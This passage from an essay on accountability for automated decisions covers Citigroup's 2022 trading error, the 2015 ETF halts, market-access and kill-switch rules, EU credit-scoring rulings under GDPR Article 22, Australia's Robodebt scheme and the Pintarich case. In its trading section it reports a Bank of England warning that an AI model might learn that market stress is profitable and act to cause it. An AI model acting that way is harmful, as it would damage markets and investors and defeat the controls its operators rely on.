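| Still able to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended. Nearly all of the 284 orders that reached the trading system led to some sales, because the system suspended most of them only after they had traded a small amount. One European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

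The hard blocks worked as Citigroup had set them. They cancelled any order for a single company's shares worth more than $2 billion, or for more than 200 million shares. None of them measured the whole basket, so many orders below those limits could pass together. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013. It was set at $4 billion by the time of the error and would have cancelled everything. The London desk had only a soft version, and its warning that day did not show the basket's value because of the missing price data.

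At 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, the trader looked at a different screen, expecting a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

The same person had missed the error twice and then caught it before anyone else. Better information does not fully explain the difference, since the final box had plainly stated the $196 billion. But that box came after hundreds of warnings and was easy to click through out of habit, much like the permission prompts in coding agents. The later screen contradicted a figure the trader had in mind. The trader also had time to notice, because the trading program was spreading the sale over the whole day. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling after 14 minutes would have helped little.

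Citigroup also employed people to watch for such errors, but the team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching news services for the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

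Within two weeks, Citigroup began blocking basket orders above $4 billion in London and cut the limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would still allow a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader meant to sell. A lower limit would catch more errors but also reject more genuine orders.

Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the error two years later. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have reduced the sales.

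### When the halts got in the way

Price bands also caused problems on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off that began with worries about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 trading halts that day. About 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

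Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper than those shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. This becomes risky when they cannot trade or value some of the shares, so they may stop making offers, which leaves the fund with few buyers. Its price can then fall to the limit of its own band and trigger a halt, which makes other prices harder to judge.

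The SEC staff's later findings on that morning, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, are consistent with this account. In the opening minutes, the volume of offers for exchange-traded products close to the current price was more than 90% below normal. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, although they were trading elsewhere.

The bands also held back the recovery. In *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, Nadig (2015) highlights the SEC's finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. This can happen because a band is set around the average price over the last five minutes. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $95, but panicked selling has pulled that average down to $65. With a 20% band, nobody can buy the fund above $78. The band would block a buyer willing to pay $90, even though the purchase would bring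 the price closer to the basket's value.

The market-wide halt did not take place because the S&P 500 fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% limit, although a large fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. The index still used Friday's closing prices for New York-listed shares that had not yet opened there, which the SEC's staff thought had probably made the fall look smaller. A 15-minute halt might have given firms time to work out what the funds were worth, or it might only have delayed the selling.

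The ICI, which represents the fund industry, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the heads of two exchange companies agreed. In 2017, the SEC approved an amendment to the rules that keeps a pause in place until the exchange that lists the share reopens trading in it (Federal Register, 2017). This makes trading less likely to resume elsewhere without a reliable price, but it can prolong a halt.

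### Who answers for the limit

US law makes brokers responsible for stopping bad orders. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception for some checks by customers who are brokers themselves. It therefore cannot use its trust in a customer's software as a defence.

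The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own limits. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC found the statement inadequate. He had not noticed the wording and believed he was certifying the controls.

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", which in US securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC did not need to decide how much blame the technician deserved. Knight had already lost far more than $12 million on the trades, which also gave some other investors worse prices and benefited others.

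The British regulators also fined Citigroup's London firm, the FCA £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The trader's mistake started the sale, but both notices focus on the missing block, the badly designed pop-up and the failed monitoring. This avoids making the trader a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failures. It also seems fair, because the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

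The UK rules resemble those of the EU, whose MiFID II directive makes investment firms that trade by algorithm responsible for their own limits. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must also control their orders. The EU is more specific than the US about how to halt trading. Its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and software that disables a trading system after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router. The US rule does not mention a kill switch by name, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises brokers that the case suggests they need controls that halt a malfunctioning system.

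European rules on algorithmic trading already cover trading by AI models. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition applies whether the computer uses a formula or a neural network.

AI could still create a problem that limits at individual firms would miss. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI models could lead many firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. If twenty firms' models sell at once, each firm could stay within its own limits while the market falls by 7%. The market-wide halt would stop trading, but perhaps no broker would have broken the access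 rule.

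## Credit scores that amount to decisions

In consumer lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another acts on it, so each can say that the other made the decision. The EU's highest court addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the court had to decide whether the score behind that binding action was already a decision under data protection law.

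### A refusal involving two companies

According to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026), SCHUFA is a private company with data on more than 68 million people. To predict whether someone will repay a loan, it looks at how people with similar characteristics have behaved in the past. Lenders, phone companies and landlords use the result.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers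 made the decisions about contracts.

The lender was not a party to the case and never had to give its own account. It could have argued that one of its employees had made the decision, or that it could not explain another company's calculation. The regional data protection regulator rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The court asked the CJEU whether producing such a score was itself an automated decision.

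### What Article 22 forbids

The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

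A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice, a human usually becomes involved after the refusal and only if the applicant asks; otherwise the refusal stands.

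Article 22 therefore applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. SCHUFA argued that the first condition was not met because it supplied information and left the decisions to others.

The CJEU held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was automated because it was profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The score affected the applicant through the way lenders used it. The Court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

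Under this reasoning, the automation occurs at the agency and the effect occurs at the lender. The agency's calculation is therefore still automated even if a loan officer clicks "confirm". The officer's involvement matters only if they exercise enough independent judgement that the lender no longer draws strongly on the score.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. People subject to Article 22 decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the lender generally would not have it. In the earlier car loan example, the bank knows that the applicant scored 540 and needed 580, but only the scoring company knows how many points she lost for the late phone bill.

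One can object that a score alone affects nobody, because it may sit in a file for years before a lender asks for it, and the applicant loses the loan only when the lender refuses. The law could instead have required lenders to obtain an explanation from the agency and pass it on. This would have filled the gap in information but left the agency outside the ban. The Court's solution seems better because it gives duties to the company that can correct the calculation.

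The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions, and the only German law that might have authorised its scoring regulated the use of scores, not their production. OQ could not get her loan through this case, because it concerned only the regulator's refusal to act against SCHUFA.

### Three ways to use the same score

It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. If a lender's software refuses every applicant who scores below 580, the score is a decision by the credit agency, and the refusal is a second automated decision, by the lender. Both companies then need an exception to the ban on automated decisions.

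At the second lender, an officer considers the score together with the applicant's income, rent and savings. This lender draws strongly on the score if the score often changes the outcome. It could test this by reassessing the 200 applications with each score raised to 650 and everything else unchanged. If ten refusals became approvals, the score would have mattered little, whereas 150 changes would suggest that the other evidence had little effect on most decisions.

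The third lender's officers override the score in 30% of the low-scoring cases, so they approve 60 of the 200 applicants and refuse 140. That 70% refusal rate is well below the "almost all cases" that the German court found. But "draws strongly" does not have to mean "almost always follows", and an applicant with a low score would still need an officer to override it. If the same officers refused only 5% of applicants above the cut-off, a court could reasonably find that the score played the determining role, although some of the difference between the two refusal rates would reflect the weaker finances of people with low scores.

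The 30% would mean something else if the officers overrode only good scores. If they refused many applicants whom the score favoured but never approved anyone below 580, a low score would still decide the outcome.

The third lender's own refusals would probably fall outside Article 22 if its officers really considered each case, even if the agency's score fell within it. The agency may also be unable to tell which kind of lender it is dealing with. It could send all three the same score and make an automated decision in one case but not in another. An applicant is even less able to find out, because she sees only one refusal.

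### What the applicant can learn

In February 2025 the CJEU decided in case C-203/22 what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically, and she had failed its check despite a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

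The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which data it had used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not use either to contest a refusal.

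For the woman with a score of 540, a useful explanation might be that she would have scored 590 without the late phone bill, and that the bank's cut-off was 580. She could then check whether the bill was hers. The agency can supply the score without the bill and the bank can supply the cut-off, so she may need to ask both.

Changing one item at a time can also mislead. Suppose she had two late bills that each lowered her score by 30 points. If only one had been left out, she would have scored 570, still below the cut-off, so varying one bill at a time would make it seem that neither had mattered. She would have scored 600 and received the loan if both had been left out.

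Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. This prevents the company from ruling on its own claim, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. However, an applicant may have to start legal proceedings over a phone contract worth €120 a year.

### Two authorities apply the rule

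Regulators applied the judgments in two decisions in September 2025, both described by the German data protection website datenschutz-notizen. In the Austrian case, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the contract and then rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part. The supplier's software had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

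The authority accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for failing to explain the process properly. But KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law that authorised its decision and no explicit consent, so its part was illegal. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores from the consumer's data for automated decisions unless the consumer consented.

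The refusal was therefore lawful for the electricity supplier that made it but unlawful for the credit agency that supplied the score, because under the SCHUFA judgment each company has to justify its own automated decision. The prohibition covered only the complainant's data, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone else a supplier rejects in this way.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for inadequately explaining its automated credit card refusals, not for automating them. The company's software had rejected applications without human intervention, and the company had answered applicants' questions with standard phrases.

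No employee could be blamed for either decision, because none had looked at the applications. In this respect, responsibility is clearer when a decision is fully automated than when an employee hurriedly signs off on it.

### A score that people can calculate themselves

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data and gives each person up to 999 points. The criteria include the age of the oldest credit card, the number of recent credit enquiries and any failures to pay. SCHUFA described the reform as voluntary, but Huertas reports that commentators thought the Court's rulings had made greater openness effectively unavoidable.

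People can now see how much a missed payment lowers their score. Someone with no payment problems receives 264 points for that criterion. A person who has just settled a problem receives 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. The difference from a clean record is 164 points at first and 112 after two years. If the problem remains unsettled, SCHUFA does not calculate a score, and the lender has to decide how to interpret the missing score.

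The new score is so simple that it comes close to a technical trigger. Mistakes are easier to find, but the score contains no more information about the applicant's circumstances. Someone who missed a payment while in hospital loses the same 164 points as someone who ignored the bill.

People cannot tell from the score why a lender refused them unless they also know the lender's cut-off. Many lenders were still using older scores when the reform began. About a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's industry-specific scores had switched to the new one by March, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Consumers can look up the new score for free, but the lender that refused them may have used an older one.

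SCHUFA says 83% of people stay in the same class under the new system, 9% move up and 8% move down. It also says tests by its corporate customers confirmed that the system is highly accurate. If 12 criteria predict repayment about as well as 250, it is harder to argue that accurate scoring requires a calculation people can't understand.

### The attempt to loosen the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. The three exceptions would have remained, but a company could have called automation necessary for a contract even if a person could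 have made the decision.

A regulator or court can currently ask whether a human alternative would have worked equally well. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposed wording to an earlier case. Four Uber drivers had challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Under the proposed wording, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a person could have done the work.

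The study's sponsor represents workers' interests. Even with a stronger argument, Uber might not have won. For credit, the change would probably have helped lenders more than credit agencies. The Austrian authority had already accepted a supplier's automated check as necessary, and KSV1870's problem was that it had no contract with the consumer.

Another part of the package could have affected credit applicants more. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. OQ's case began with a request for personal data, and under the Commission's proposal, an applicant who wanted her data to dispute a refused loan might have had to defend her motives first. The Council's February draft would instead allow such a refusal only if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as requesting data to extract a payment.

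The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, also moved away from the change to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that the change appeared to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the changes to data protection law and lists none to Article 22.

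The change could still return. The European Parliament has not adopted its position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Final negotiations between the three institutions had not begun by late November. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that the responsible commissioner hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to one of Parliament's members expected the work to continue beyond February. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

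### Britain allows what the EU forbids

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The new rules on automated decisions, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have applied since 5 February 2026. A lender can now usually let software refuse a loan without relying on a contract, a specific law or the applicant's consent. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

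These safeguards apply only to significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful involvement in regulations that Parliament must approve.

The Uber judgment and older European guidelines suggest what the term should require. The guidelines, which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The hurried loan officer in the earlier example would fail simply by not considering all the relevant data, and an officer whose manager punished every departure from the score would lack real authority.

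The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if someone could stop it, even if that person never looked at it. Baum and Laux would call this person "on the loop". An ordinary lender could not safely rely on such a person to avoid the safeguards.

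British law gives lenders less reason than EU law to have someone sign automated refusals as a formality. In the EU, a signature may exempt a lender's own refusal from the general ban on solely automated decisions. In Britain, it would only spare the lender from providing the safeguards, and those may cost less than employing people to sign refusals. If a lender wrongly described a quick signature as meaningful involvement, an applicant would lose her rights under these rules to a human review and to contest the result.

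The British rules also focus on the decision to refuse the loan, and it is uncertain whether a credit agency's score would count as a separate decision. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. If they did not follow it, the applicant could again face a lender that cannot explain the score and an agency that says it made no decision.

### Would a person at the bank have changed the outcome?

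Even a conscientious loan officer might not have helped OQ. She believed some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong, but SCHUFA would not tell even her how it had weighed each item. An officer who saw only a low score could not have detected such a mistake. A loan officer is more useful when they know something the score leaves out, for example that the applicant has just started a better-paid job.

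*The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on whether officers notice when software treats groups unfairly. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI system and others with advice from one that discriminated.

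The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they had the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some influence. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

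The experiment did not involve real applicants at the participants' own firms, where a complaint or lawsuit might make people more careful. It also tested whether participants resisted discrimination, not whether they could spot a factual error, such as a phone bill that belongs to somebody else. But its main result is consistent with the coding-agent and insurance cases, in which people approved most of what the software proposed.

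Discrimination is also hard to see one application at a time. Suppose a bank's software recommends loans for 60% of men and 50% of equally creditworthy women. An officer who reviews 20 women's applications would see about 10 recommendations instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 10,000 women, the same bias would mean 1,000 fewer recommendations, and an analyst comparing the totals would find it quickly. The bank could then correct the model for everyone, including applicants who would not have asked for a human review.

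## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Raising a debt was the binding action, because collection could follow without anyone considering the case again. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that the method was neither accurate nor lawful.

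Robodebt used simple rules and no machine learning. The software compared two figures, divided one by a number of fortnights and applied the benefit rules to the result. It still belongs with credit scoring and face matching because its output took effect against people whose circumstances nobody had examined. It also shows that software can do a lot of harm while working exactly as its designers intended.

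### A year's pay divided by 26

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Recipients therefore declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services every two weeks, while employers told the tax office what they had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report, describes how the software compared the two records. If they differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient gave no acceptable explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

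Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully declaring that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

Suppose a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An averaged income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$425. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,077.50. She actually owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for the fortnights when she was working, but this doesn't offset the supposed debt because she claimed no benefit then.

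The result depended on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging would be wrong for a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

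Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage, and the department had occasionally used it before, usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but the department knew before the scheme began that averaging rarely produced the correct amount.

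### What happened when nobody replied

Human Services had matched tax and benefit records for years. It used to select about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

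The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers working at the old pace would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so it could not afford to have officers investigate each case. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department also left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online.

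Robodebt therefore changed what happened when a recipient did not reply. Previously, an officer still had to obtain evidence from the employer, but under Robodebt, silence led to income averaging and often to a debt. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how debts were then recovered. Someone still receiving benefits had 28 days after the debt notice to arrange repayment before the system began withholding part of their payments. The department could also order the tax office or a bank to hand over a person's money, and software generated most of these orders.

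In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond. At that rate, around 520,000 of the planned reviews would end in averaging. Many former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government accounts, and some first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Even people who replied could end up with an averaged debt. The website showed them the employer's name and total pay, and asked whether these were correct. The woman in the example would naturally confirm that she had earned A$26,000 that year, because the website did not warn her that the software would divide this total across the whole year. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

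The department defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. That figure was probably far too low, because it treated every debt as correct, including those of people who had never seen the letter. The insurance appeal figures have the same weakness, since they are little guide to the refusals that nobody contested.

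### Why a manual step was not enough

Staff ran the scheme by hand from July 2015, before the online system was ready, and like that system they relied on averaging when recipients did not reply. The programme greatly increased the department's use of averaging even with people doing the work. This history only partly supports a lawyer's summary of the inquiry's main message, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that there should have been a human in the loop.

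In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the minister responsible added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. For several months, the department also stopped averaging in cases where the recipient had not completed the review. It then resumed averaging, using it for roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated in the three financial years from mid-2017.

An officer who is given the same yearly total as the system and told to divide it the same way will get the same wrong answer. A whistle-blower quoted by Self Employed Australia said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Another compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and in January 2017 wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns.

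The older reviews offered better protection because officers had to look for evidence and could compel employers to provide it. Software could have kept this protection by requesting exact pay dates from the employer whenever a welfare recipient did not reply. This would have taken longer and produced fewer debts, so the savings would have been much smaller.

### How the scheme ended

Recipients could appeal to an administrative tribunal if they could work out how Human Services had calculated the debt. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because average income did not prove what a recipient had earned in a particular fortnight, and in one March 2017 decision the tribunal found the practice unlawful. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were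 unlikely to hear of them.

Two women, Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Masterton sued first, and the department then recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone, and shortly afterwards, in November, it settled Amato's case. The court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

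In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and agreed to a further settlement in 2025. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are to receive compensation, and that in September 2026 the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

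The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who received a demand but never paid. Refunds could not undo all the harm. The inquiry heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

### Can a computer make a decision?

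Amato's case depended on evidence, so the court did not have to settle whether software can make a legal decision. A year earlier, another Federal Court of Australia case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), had come close to that question. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the officer did not read before it went out.

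The letter said that the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. The officer, who wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest, had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax.

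All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there had been no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

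Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the idea of a decision "cannot be static" when agencies already rely on software to make decisions in bulk. He thought the test was whether the letter came from the agency's normal work and would look like a decision to an outsider. The officer had authority over the request and had deliberately produced the letter. If the officer had dictated it and signed it without noticing a typist's error, the tax office could not have claimed that no decision existed. Kerr also doubted that such cases would remain rare.

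Kerr's approach seems fairer to people who have to rely on official letters, because they can read the letter but can't find out what the officer was thinking. Agencies could still have corrected some mistakes under this approach, since the law sometimes lets them set aside a seriously flawed decision and make a new one. The tax office chose not to rely on that argument. Pintarich might also have had a claim based on contract or on his reliance on the letter, but he raised these points only on appeal and the court refused to consider them. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal (Sladen Legal, *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*).

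If the majority's reasoning means that a decision always requires a mental process, a fully automated debt notice from a process like Robodebt may not be a decision. A recipient could then argue that the debt was invalid, but an agency might reply that there was no decision to appeal against. The majority did not go that far, because it accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Pintarich's case was also different, because his letter resulted from a template error and nobody had set up the computer to decide whether to cancel his interest.

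### Making the computer's decision the official's own

Parliament can avoid the problem by stating in a statute that a computer program's decision is treated as the agency's own, which lawyers call a deeming provision. Kerr pointed to section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Social security law also allows computers to make decisions under the control of the department's secretary, its most senior official, according to BTW Media (2026).

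A deeming provision prevents an agency from arguing that nobody decided, and it gives the affected person a decision to challenge and an official who must defend it. It does not make the decision correct, however, and Robodebt would have been unlawful even if every notice had counted as the secretary's personal decision, because neither the secretary nor a computer acting in the secretary's name could lawfully infer a debt from an average.

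Deeming also suits questions that fixed rules can answer, such as whether two business names are identical, better than questions that are hard to reduce to rules. Cancelling interest on a tax debt, for example, may require someone to judge whether special circumstances make it fair. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. It also warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether such a system would make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria where each case needs to be judged on its merits.

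### What ministers, officials and lawyers knew

Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody could have predicted what a machine would do, but government lawyers identified Robodebt's main problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 informed Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

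The inquiry found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Mark Withnell, a senior official, deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It did not find that the two officials involved in removing the reference to averaging from a draft intended to mislead anyone. It also did not blame Marise Payne, then minister for human services, for trusting the proposal's assurances. Morrison called the findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated" and contradicted by documents, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

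The inquiry also criticised later ministers. It found that Christian Porter and Michael Keenan had failed to make sure the scheme was legal, and that Alan Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. It also found that Stuart Robert had cited figures on the debts' accuracy that he knew could not be right. Robert said he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme.

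Lawyers could have stopped the scheme sooner. In 2017, a Social Services lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote a new advice that supported averaging as a last resort. The inquiry concluded that a colleague had pressured her and that she had most likely known the new advice was wrong. The department then gave a false explanation of the contradiction between the two advices to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. His report did not question the legality of averaging, and ministers used it to defend the scheme. The chief lawyer at Human Services knew that the legal arguments were weak but assured a new head of the department that they were strong. In 2018, an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

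Blame went mainly to senior people rather than to frontline staff, who had little control over the system and some of whom had warned that its debts were wrong. This differs from the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes, in which blame falls on people who had little control. The government paid the refunds and compensation out of public money, so the people whom the inquiry blamed did not pay for them personally.

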